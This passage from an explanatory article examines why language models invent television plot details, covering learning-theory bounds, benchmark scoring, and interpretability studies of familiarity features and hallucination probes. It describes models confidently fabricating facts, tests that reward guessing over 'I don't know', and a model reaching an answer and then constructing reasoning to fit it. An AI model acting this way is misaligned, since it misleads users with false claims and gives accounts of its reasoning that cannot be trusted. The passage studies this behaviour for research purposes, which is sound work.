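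That second result is shaky. Elsewhere in the paper, with the number of shared articles held constant, the models were more accurate about more famous films, not less. The safer conclusion is that a show's fame may help a little but can't make up for how few people have written down a given detail.

Researchers could test this on television shows. The software that built WikiProfile runs automatically, and its makers intended it for other collections of text too. Running the full test on a leading model costs about $500. A television version could give a model part of a fan wiki's recap, stop just before a detail, and check whether the model can supply it. If the model could, but then got the same detail wrong in a summary, the error would be a failure of recall. If it couldn't, the detail was probably never stored, and neither more thinking nor rewording the question would reliably produce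 it. Many details of minor subplots may be like this, including those that appear only once in the training text, for which learning theory predicts a minimum rate of error.

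## What learning theory predicts

Learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can learn from examples, helps explain why a model that never learned a plot detail so often makes one up when it could answer "I don't know."

In a 2025 preprint and a 2026 article in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes models toward false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true. Later training could remove these errors, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. The mathematics applies to facts of any kind, but nobody seems to have tested it on television plots.

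### Recognizing a true text and writing one

Kalai and colleagues start with all the plausible texts a model could produce, leaving out gibberish. They divide these into two sets: V, the valid texts, which contain nothing false and include "I don't know", and E, the errors, which contain at least one falsehood.

They then imagine an exam with one question about each text: is it valid? Half of the texts are true, each appearing as often as it does in the source of the training text. The other half are errors picked evenly from E. The model counts as marking a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as marking it invalid otherwise.

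Theorem 1 connects the exam to what the model writes:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate, the probability that a text it produces is false.
- err_iiv is its misclassification rate, the share of the "is it valid?" exam that it gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors. There are usually many more ways to get a plot detail wrong than right, so |V|/|E| is small.
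- δ (delta) measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that scores above the threshold and the share of the training source that does.

A model that can't tell true versions of a plot from false ones must therefore write many false ones, unless δ is large.

The proof treats the two kinds of wrong answer on the exam separately. Suppose the model marks a false text as valid. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model gives this one a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

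Suppose the true texts that the model marks as false make up 30% of the training source. They make up 15% of the exam, because only half of the exam is true. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output must also come from texts at or below the threshold. True texts in that group can supply at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be false.

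### A police officer with fifty possible names

In shubhamg's *Seinfeld* test, models often invented a name for the police officer whom Jerry dates. Suppose that 50 first names are plausible, only one is right, and a model with no information gives each name a 2% probability.

The threshold is 1/49, or about 2.04%, so the model marks all 50 names as false and is wrong only about the true one. The true name makes up half of the exam, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. No name scores above the threshold, either in the model's output or in the training source, so δ is 0. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/49 − 0, or about 0.980. The actual error rate is 49/50, or 0.98, which is almost exactly the minimum.

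The table compares this with three other models facing the same question.

| What the model does | Misclassification | δ | Minimum error from the theorem | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.98 |
| Gives the true name 98% and spreads the rest | 0 | 0.02 | None | 0.02 |
| Always gives the same wrong name | 0.51 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | None | 0 |

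The models in the last two rows are as badly calibrated as possible, so the theorem sets no useful minimum on how often either is wrong. One is never wrong, but the other always is, so poor calibration doesn't make a model truthful.

When a model has no information about which of 50 names belongs to an officer, pretraining favors spreading probability evenly across them. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If a recap names the officer, the penalty for the even spread is ln 50, or about 3.9. Putting 99% on one wrong name and dividing the rest among the others would raise the penalty to about 8.5. Putting 90% on "I don't know" and dividing the rest among the 50 names would give a penalty of about 6.2, because the recap's writer knew the name and wrote it instead of "I don't know".

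The even spread of probability across names accurately reflects the model's lack of information about the name. The false statement appears when the software draws one name from the spread and prints it. The user reads that the officer is called Gretchen, with no sign that the name had a probability of 2%.

The same penalty keeps δ small. If texts above the threshold were more common in a model's output than in the training source, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training tends to make that adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were correct after pretraining, but matched less closely after later training with rewards.

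The theorem therefore predicts errors for models that have only been pretrained. The chatbots that people ask about television have all had post-training, which can make δ large, for instance by teaching a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues want this to happen, because a model that never hallucinates has to be poorly calibrated in their sense.

### Details that the training text mentions once

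The theorem doesn't give the misclassification rate for any particular kind of fact. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate that depends on how often each fact appears. They assume that every question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. Then, with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

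Here N is the number of training examples, and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. Suppose that six of ten sentences about an episode of *Friends* describe the trivia contest, two describe Ross's quiz cards, and the other two each describe a different joke. Two of the four facts appear once, but the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, because N includes every repetition of a fact.

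The other terms can be large. With 100 million examples, at least 49 wrong answers to every question and a δ of zero, a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 14%. With only 10,000 examples, the term containing N would be about 0.9, and the formula would give no minimum. The same happens if a question has very few wrong answers. A question about which of the six friends did something has five, so the term for wrong answers is 2/5, which is more than the 20% singleton rate.

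The proof rests on facts that the training text never mentions, so the result does not imply that models must get once-mentioned facts wrong. It uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of examples seen exactly once is a good guide to how often the next example will be something new. If one in five sentences seen so far about a show reports something that no other sentence has reported, about one in five of the next sentences will probably report something new.

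Training gives the model no information about those unseen facts, so in their proof Kalai and colleagues can treat the right answers as if they were chosen after training ended. They also construct a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen, even once, and guesses only on the rest. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the proven minimum can't be raised much.

The result suggests that models are at risk of making errors about the many small events in a television episode that are rarely mentioned. If a high proportion of the details in the training text appear only once, many more are probably missing from it. No one seems to have counted these one-off details for television, so the formula can't yet give a figure for any show.

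Two of the formula's assumptions fit television badly. It assumes that facts are random, but plot details follow patterns. A model that has learned Joey's habits has a better than even chance of guessing who ate the last sandwich, so it may make fewer errors than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that people's questions match the training text, with well-covered facts coming up most often. A user who asks for every scene in order is asking about many events that few people wrote about, and the error rate on such a request could be much higher.

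### Tests on film credits and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship on facts about films. Each fact was a list from IMdb of an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They trained very simple models on 10,000 of these lists at a time. The models choose each item based only on the item before it, so they can easily attach one film's director to another film's cast.

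Miao and Kearns varied how often the facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The models' calibration also got worse, which allowed the hallucination rate to stay so far below the share of facts seen once.

They then trained four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 invented biographies, varying the share of facts that appeared only once from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when this share was lower. To test the role of calibration, they deliberately made it worse by repeating some examples. In the smallest model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when asked directly for a fact held steady, though it would have kept improving slowly without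 the repetition.

The effect was less consistent in the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced their hallucination rate by 8% to 10%, but repeating them at the end increased it. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. A model trained this way on *Friends*, for example, might mention the trivia contest in summaries of other episodes.

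These experiments are good evidence that the relationship holds in the setting where Kalai and Vempala proved it, but weaker evidence about frontier models, which are thousands of times larger and learn from text that people wrote for other purposes. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

Developers often remove duplicate passages from training text. Miao and Kearns question whether this is always wise, since repetition helps a model tell a fact from a plausible alternative. This may matter for television because, if ten sites copy the same recap, removing nine of the copies can leave a plot detail that appears only once.

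### Why errors survive later training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that nothing in theory stops developers from cutting the hallucination rate to zero this way. The explanation for why they haven't involves incentives.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

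Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it scores 64 and makes 36 errors on average, so it ranks higher on accuracy than if it had abstained.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests from four public leaderboards, consulted in June 2025, to see how common this kind of scoring is.

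| Test | What it covers | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| MATH, hardest level | Competition mathematics | None |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Software repairs | None |
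| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | None |
| WildBench | Real users' requests | Partial |

Even WildBench may reward invented details. Its graders use a ten-point scale, on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a useful-looking answer with false details.

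None of the ten tests is designed to measure how well a model remembers fiction. One of IFEval's sample tasks is to summarize a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words without using commas. But IFEval scores whether the model followed the instructions, so an invented fact need not lower the score.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their results. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination either. A model could get every answer wrong, state 0% confidence each time, and be perfectly calibrated.

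The mathematics describes the best strategy for getting a high score. It is simple and hard to dispute, but it doesn't prove that chatbots invent scenes because of leaderboards. Developers also have other goals. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for example, rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Companies that compete on much the same tests have also produced models whose guess rates differ widely, so developers evidently have a good deal of choice, even if the usual scoring discourages abstention.

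### "Shameless guesses"

The comparison with exams has led some people to reject the word "hallucination". In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the word makes models seem crazy, when they are guessing as students do. He imagines a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin but writes an essay about it anyway, crediting Thomas Edison, connecting the machine to the drink called gin, and citing a historian named John Smith. Few people would do this, because the tiny chance of a better grade isn't worth the embarrassment. Alexander says that models have no shame and that their training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones.

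Alexander had planned to call the errors lies, citing research in which models showed internal signs of deception while hallucinating. Friends talked him out of it because a model that makes something up has no better answer to hide.

Several readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed with parts of this. One objected that pretraining does punish wrong guesses, because a model assigns probabilities to all possible next tokens and is penalized for giving too little to the one that follows. That is correct. In the figures for the police officer's name, the penalty is larger for putting a high probability on a wrong name than for spreading the probability out. The idea that wrong guesses go unpunished fits the accuracy tests used after pretraining much better.

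Another reader preferred "confabulation" and doubted that models "know" they are making things up. Others thought models often have the right answer and give it when asked again.

"Guess" describes the officer's name well, but it is less apt for the dream that ChatGPT added to *The Sopranos*, because someone trying to be right wouldn't guess so many specific details at once. If the scene contained ten details, each with a one-in-five chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in ten million. Alexander's answer is that even wild guesses sometimes turn out to be right over trillions of tokens of training. A simpler explanation is that pretraining scores each token separately rather than the scene as a whole. Once the text has placed Tony at the door of a dark house, a likely next word is a good prediction whether or not the scene exists.

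The word also suggests that a model lacks the correct detail. This is true if the detail was missing from the training text, but not if the model encoded it and failed to recall it.

### Are the errors incurable?

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that better training or design could not entirely eliminate hallucination, and that the goal should be to reduce and manage it.

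This conclusion rests on a proof from the theory of computation. One can in principle list every possible language model, because each is a computer program. One can then take the inputs one at a time and define the "correct" answer to each as something other than what a chosen model gives. Each model is chosen infinitely often, so it is wrong on infinitely many inputs. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related argument that links a model's detection of its own hallucinations to the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case.

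The proof is valid, but its "correct" answers are constructed to make the models fail. Nobody chose the events of *Friends* that way. The show has a finite number of episodes, and a plain database could store what happens in each one. The proof also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination wherever the constructed truth doesn't accept it. If it didn't, a model that always abstained would be a counterexample.

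Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but deny that it matters in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability. For example, a model might fail on all of the infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly anyone will ask one. They prove that suitable training can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired if there is enough good data and the trainer knows roughly how long the inputs will be. They attribute frequent failures to the data or the algorithm.

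That reply answers the argument from computation, but it is of limited help with questions about obscure subplots. The proof assumes nothing about the structure of language or of the truth, so "enough" data presumably means examples covering nearly everything people are likely to ask. For small plot details, that text may not exist, which is the same shortage that the singleton rate measures.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucinations are inevitable only in models fresh from pretraining. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. A television version that stored an episode guide would never invent a dream for Tony Soprano, but it also couldn't write a new summary for a particular reader.

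Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data. Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework assumes that the training data are true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. Das and Srivastava prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates will also hallucinate. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't prevent hallucination if the model still produces new statements. More training data alone can't eliminate the errors either, though it may give the model fewer occasions to innovate.

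The result depends on the strong assumption that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true, which doesn't hold for plots. A model that has learned that Paulie and Christopher are lost in the snow can add that they are cold, which is far more likely to be true than that they are at the beach. The framework also defines facts without reference to meaning. A statement counts as a fact if it could occur in the source of the training text, and as a hallucination if it couldn't. The proof is therefore a reason to distrust new plot events in a summary, but not to distrust every new sentence.

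These results rule out a model that answers every question about a show, including questions its training text didn't cover, and is always right. A chatbot can still avoid inventing scenes by abstaining or by repeating only what it has stored.

### Errors on facts that appear many times

The singleton result can't explain why a model gets a well-documented event wrong. If the training text repeats every relevant fact, the singleton rate is zero and so is the minimum error rate. This fits the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. But models also make mistakes about widely described events in famous shows, which is much of what makes these errors puzzling.

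*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) calls an answer that contradicts facts in the training data "false memorization" and an error about something the data didn't cover "false generalization." The singleton result explains only false generalization.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the gap, using invented references as their example. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as publishers' pages, authors' websites and other works' reference lists, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. The researchers suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing this sort of information, and note that a database of titles would be more reliable.

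Theorem 1 does allow for such failures, because a model with a poor way of representing facts will also do badly on the "is it valid?" exam. For example, an old kind of language model chose each word using only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it would use only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common and these are the only choices, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however many examples of the two sentences it is trained on.

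Modern models have different weaknesses, such as counting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials, and each time it answered either two or three. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one D. If the two models had similar training text, as Kalai and colleagues assume, their answers differed because of how they used that text.

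The *Gilligan's Island* question may be a similar case. A model that can recall an episode's plot from its title but not the title from the plot is a poor model for that question, however many episode guides it has learned from. In the theory, this counts as misclassification for one wording of the question and not for another, but there is no way to predict from the theory which wordings will fail or how often.

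The theorems also don't account for leading questions. Kalai and colleagues list unusual prompts as a separate cause of error, since a model may do badly on questions unlike those in its training text. One example is asking where the bullet hits Valery in his apartment. Nobody shoots him there, so few people write about it. The training text can also be wrong. Fans misremember episodes and write stories about events that never happened on screen, and a model may repeat them. The theorems assume error-free text, so these mistakes add to the minimum error rate they predict.

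## What researchers find inside models

Training can teach a chatbot to abstain, but the model still has to distinguish the questions it should answer from those it shouldn't. In the numbers that several models compute before writing the first word of an answer, researchers have found signals that respond to whether a name is familiar. A famous show's name would easily register as familiar, even if the model couldn't recall what happens in a particular episode.

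### Features, and how researchers test them

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, has 28 layers, each producing 2,048 numbers per token. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually helps represent many unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

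x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the model's list of numbers and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each a is that feature's current strength. Researchers train the features to match x closely with very few active, so nearly all the a's are zero. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used a dictionary of 32,768 features for Qwen3-1.7B, with 50 active at a time.

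Researchers read the passages that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "basketball". To test the label, they change the numbers while the model is running, which is called steering. Adding a multiple of d to x strengthens the feature, and subtracting one suppresses it. If strengthening an "unknown film" feature makes the model decline to answer, the feature must influence the answer and not just accompany it.

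A linear probe, a simpler tool, is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. Researchers fit it to labeled examples so that it predicts something, such as whether the coming answer will be wrong. A successful probe shows that the numbers contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

### *12 Angry Men* and "20 Angry Men"

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, using films, songs, cities and basketball players from the public database Wikidata. They studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

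The researchers first had the model complete statements about each subject. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. A film could therefore count as known even if the model was wrong about its director.

The researchers then compared how often each feature was active for known and unknown subjects. The features that best separated the two were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of subject. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responds to *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another responds to the nonexistent "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

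The steering test used 100 questions about unknown subjects. Without steering, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model declined to answer some of them. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, it declined nearly all of them. When they prevented every part of the model from writing to that feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

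These features came from the base model, which had only been pretrained, yet they changed how the chat model behaved. Post-training may therefore have linked the new refusal behavior to an existing representation of familiarity.

The pushes were strong, about twice the overall size of the numbers they altered. Kazei steered the same small Gemma model with a different refusal pattern and pushes no larger than the numbers being altered. These pushes turned only 30% to 40% of the model's wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random pushes of the same size. The near-total refusal in the earlier test shows what the feature can do when pushed hard, which may be more than it does in an ordinary conversation.

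The "unknown" feature also affects recall. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. When Gemma completes a statement about a film, early heads gather information from the whole title at its last token. Later heads carry facts about the film, such as its director, from that token to the position where the next word will appear. These later heads attend more to a known title than to an unknown one. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even for a known title, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. Recognition thus seems both to make an answer more likely and to help the model retrieve facts for it.

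Reading these features is more reliable than asking the model whether it knows a subject. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a film, song, city or player, it leaned toward "yes" even for the unknown ones.

### A default "can't answer" signal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to trace which features strengthened or weakened others as the model arrived at a particular word.

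Researchers asked a model, among other questions, which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognize. When they gave it only the start of a sentence about Batkin, without the chat format, it wrote that he plays pickleball. In a chat, it apologized and replied that it could not find a definitive record of him.

In the chat, features related to sports pushed the model toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them and led it to apologize. Features that respond to the chat format activate the "can't answer" group whatever the question is about. This model therefore abstains by default, and can answer only when something suppresses that default.

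When the question is about a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, features connected with him activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

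The same mechanism can let an error through. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one.

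Karpathy's name activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, Claude declined to name a paper. They think Claude recognized the name and wrongly treated this as a sign that it could answer the question. The test doesn't show whether Claude had never stored a paper by Karpathy or had stored one and failed to recall it.

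This account covers only part of what happens in the model. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question, and many of the other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes.

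### From a familiar name to a familiar show

Neither study included questions about television plots, so applying the results to television is an inference. If someone asks about a dream in *The Sopranos*, the very familiar title activates the "known answer" features, which suppress the signal that would have led to "I don't know". This can happen even if the model can't recall the dream. By the time the model needs the missing detail, it has already begun to answer and still has to produce a next word.

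That word will usually be of the right kind. In the Jordan question, Lindsey and colleagues found one pathway to "basketball" that depended on Jordan, and another, triggered by the word "sport", that favored sports in general. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports a similar division in simple prompts such as "The capital of France is". The relation ("capital of") begins to shape the output in the middle layers, but the model settles on a specific answer only in the late ones. If a model can't recall how Monica and Rachel lost their apartment, the general pathway could still supply the name of a game.

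A model may also invent a detail to prepare for something later in the story. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, were active before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. Anthropic's blog post on the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, also describes Claude settling on the result of a calculation before finding steps that lead to it.

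ChatGPT may have done something similar when it claimed that Valery's head wound was superficial, because the claim connected a shot that never happened to his actual escape. But nobody has traced how the model produced that answer, and the Anthropic researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

If recognition controls whether a model abstains, the model should abstain more readily about an obscure show than about an obscure detail of a famous one. The evidence on television is mixed. Gracenote's model gave no information for many popular American episodes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always abstained on the direct question about the *Seinfeld* polygraph. Both models must have recognized at least some of these shows, so recognizing a title doesn't always stop a model from abstaining.

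The "can't answer" features might also help explain why models deny that real episodes exist. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, these features are active both when the model lacks information and when it disputes the premise of a question. If they stay active when the premise is true, the model could falsely deny it, like the replies that no episode of *Gilligan's Island* was about mind reading.

### Is there a signal for the missing detail?

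A model could still detect its mistake if it had a separate signal for the particular fact. A signal that the dream is missing could bring back the abstention that the title had switched off. Researchers often use a score called AUROC to measure how well such signals separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that the signal puts a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one in the correct order. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

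Familiarity and accuracy are different things in the Polish Bielik models. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four of them, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to say in one sentence who each of a series of famous, obscure and invented athletes was. Even in the smallest model, a probe could distinguish the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly before the model began its answer.

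The answers about famous athletes were much less reliable. All five answers were fully correct for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes, from the smallest model to the largest. The grading was harsh, and some answers failed only because the length limit had cut them off. Under a more lenient standard, the numbers were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models mostly identified the athlete correctly but then invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski, much as a model might get a show's premise right and its plot wrong.

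Brzezinka also looked for a signal that separated right from wrong answers about the famous athletes, with inconsistent results. The best probe scored 0.93, but the data included only nine athletes about whom the model's answers were unreliable.

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) argue that calling a whole subject "known" is misleading, because a model may recall some facts about it and not others. They tested facts about films, songs, cities and footballers. For 1,865 of 3,669 subjects, the small Gemma 2 model recalled at least one fact and failed to recall at least one other. Their probe, which uses the model's internal activations just before the answer, predicted whether the model could recall a particular fact with an AUROC of about 0.90.

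This looks like the missing signal, but the test was easier than it sounds because the probe only had to separate two widely spaced groups of facts. A fact counted as known if most of its tokens were among the model's 500 most likely, and as forgotten if most were in the least likely 30% of the vocabulary. A one-token answer ranked 400th therefore counted as known, although the model would have written something else. One ranked 5,000th belonged to neither group. When a model gets a plot detail wrong, the correct detail may often fall between the two groups.

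The probe's accuracy also fell, from 82% to 65%, when other facts about the same subject came first. Guessing would give about 51%. By the middle of a summary, a model has already written many facts about the show. But Tamoyan and colleagues fitted the probe to single statements, and one fitted to longer passages might do better.

Ferrando and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from an earlier Gemma chat model, leaving out refusals. They found a feature that tends to be active before wrong answers. It also responds to text about undisclosed facts, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The feature distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, so part of that score may again reflect unfamiliar names.

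Cheang and colleagues provide the least encouraging evidence for famous shows. In Llama 3 8B, when an error draws on something the model has learned about the subject, such as saying Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the internal activity looks much like that of correct recall. The subject's name produces an equally strong response in the early layers, the middle layers carry as much information from the name to the answer, and the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few candidates in both cases.

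| Comparison | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented athletes (Brzezinka) | Four Bielik models | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Facts within reach and far out of reach (Tamoyan and colleagues) | Gemma 2 | about 0.90 |
| Right and wrong answers (Ferrando and colleagues) | Gemma 2B | 0.73 |
| Right answers and errors unrelated to the subject (Cheang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Right answers and errors that draw on the subject (Cheang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 0.58 to 0.69 |

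In the second comparison in Cheang's study, between right answers and errors like the one about Obama's birthplace, the probability Llama assigned to its answer scored 0.49, no better than chance. The researchers also trained the model to refuse when it would otherwise make one type of error. It refused 82% of new questions of that type after training on errors unrelated to the subject, but only 33% after training on errors that draw on the subject.

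Claude Opus 4.8's mistake about the *Seinfeld* polygraph also seems to draw on the subject, so the model's internal activity may contain little that marks "George" as wrong. However, Cheang and colleagues studied only short completions by two small models, and their method of sorting errors already favors those in which the name strongly influences the answer. Separate tests on other parts of the computation gave the same result.

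### Signals inside a long answer

Most of these studies read a model's activity just before a short answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) examined long answers as models wrote them. The answers covered general topics, famous people, research and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked which names, dates and citations it could support. The researchers used these labels to train probes that score every token.

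A simple probe separated invented items from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.87 in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the others. A version that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90. Comparing the meanings of several sampled answers, a common way to measure uncertainty, reached only 0.71. When set to wrongly flag 10% of supported items, the better probe caught about 70% of the invented ones. The labels were imperfect, agreeing with a human checker in 84% of 50 cases.

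So there is a signal for at least some individual details in the middle of a long answer. It might flag "Gwen", the name that Opus 4.8 invented for a police officer in *Seinfeld*. It is less likely to flag the claim that George takes the polygraph, because George and the polygraph are both real parts of the episode. Obeso and colleagues say the main limit of their method is false relationships between real things. Many plot errors are of this kind, such as a real scene placed in the wrong episode.

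It's also unclear which model's knowledge the probes measure. They worked almost as well on text written by a different model, with AUROC usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A probe may therefore be detecting the reading model's response to the text rather than how the writing model produced the detail. A model could carry such a signal without using it.

### Models that answer by default

Kazei disputes the idea that abstaining is always the default. The study tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The model refused 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions about these later events named a year. Of the 296 questions about earlier events, it got 156 wrong and refused none. For example, when asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual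 winner.

In this model, answering seems to be the default, and a recent date can trigger a refusal. A question about a 1990s sitcom would lack that trigger, so there would be no refusal for the familiar title to suppress. The Bielik models behave similarly. They refused only twice in 2,520 answers, although two-thirds of those answers were about obscure or invented athletes. Llama 3.2 3B is closer to Claude 3.5 Haiku, since it refused 475 of the 487 questions about later events that it didn't answer correctly.

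Steering Qwen toward refusal changed the start of its answers more than the rest. Under strong steering, 97% of previously wrong answers began with typical refusal wording such as "As of", but only 30% became refusals, and the others still gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its internal numbers, had about the same effect. Steering in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers but left nearly all correct answers correct. The refusal signal therefore controls how an answer opens, but a summary may contain dozens of details after that.

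Kazei found no feature that marks a confabulation in Qwen. The features most common in wrong answers related to the topic, phrasing or format. *HalluSAE* (2026), by contrast, reports features tied to particular types of hallucination, including confusion between entities. The two results don't directly conflict, because Kazei searched one dictionary of features at a single point in the model, and that dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity there.

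Models also differ in how well their internal activity predicts whether an answer will be right. Kazei measured how much a probe improved on predictions based only on the question's wording. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the improvement was about 25 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4 for Qwen3-1.7B. It was 6 for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model, so size doesn't explain the gap.

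Kazei suspects that post-training explains the difference between the models. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but incorrectly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. If that is the reason, a model's ability to detect that it lacks a plot detail may depend less on how much it has learned about the show than on whether its developers used its own mistakes to train it to refuse.

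## Trials of remedies: abstaining, searching and supplying the source

If post-training determines how readily a model declines to answer, developers should be able to reduce invented plot details without teaching the model anything new about the show. Other remedies supply the missing facts, through a web search or by giving the model the episode. The errors that each remedy removes or leaves are evidence about what caused them.

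### Answering twice

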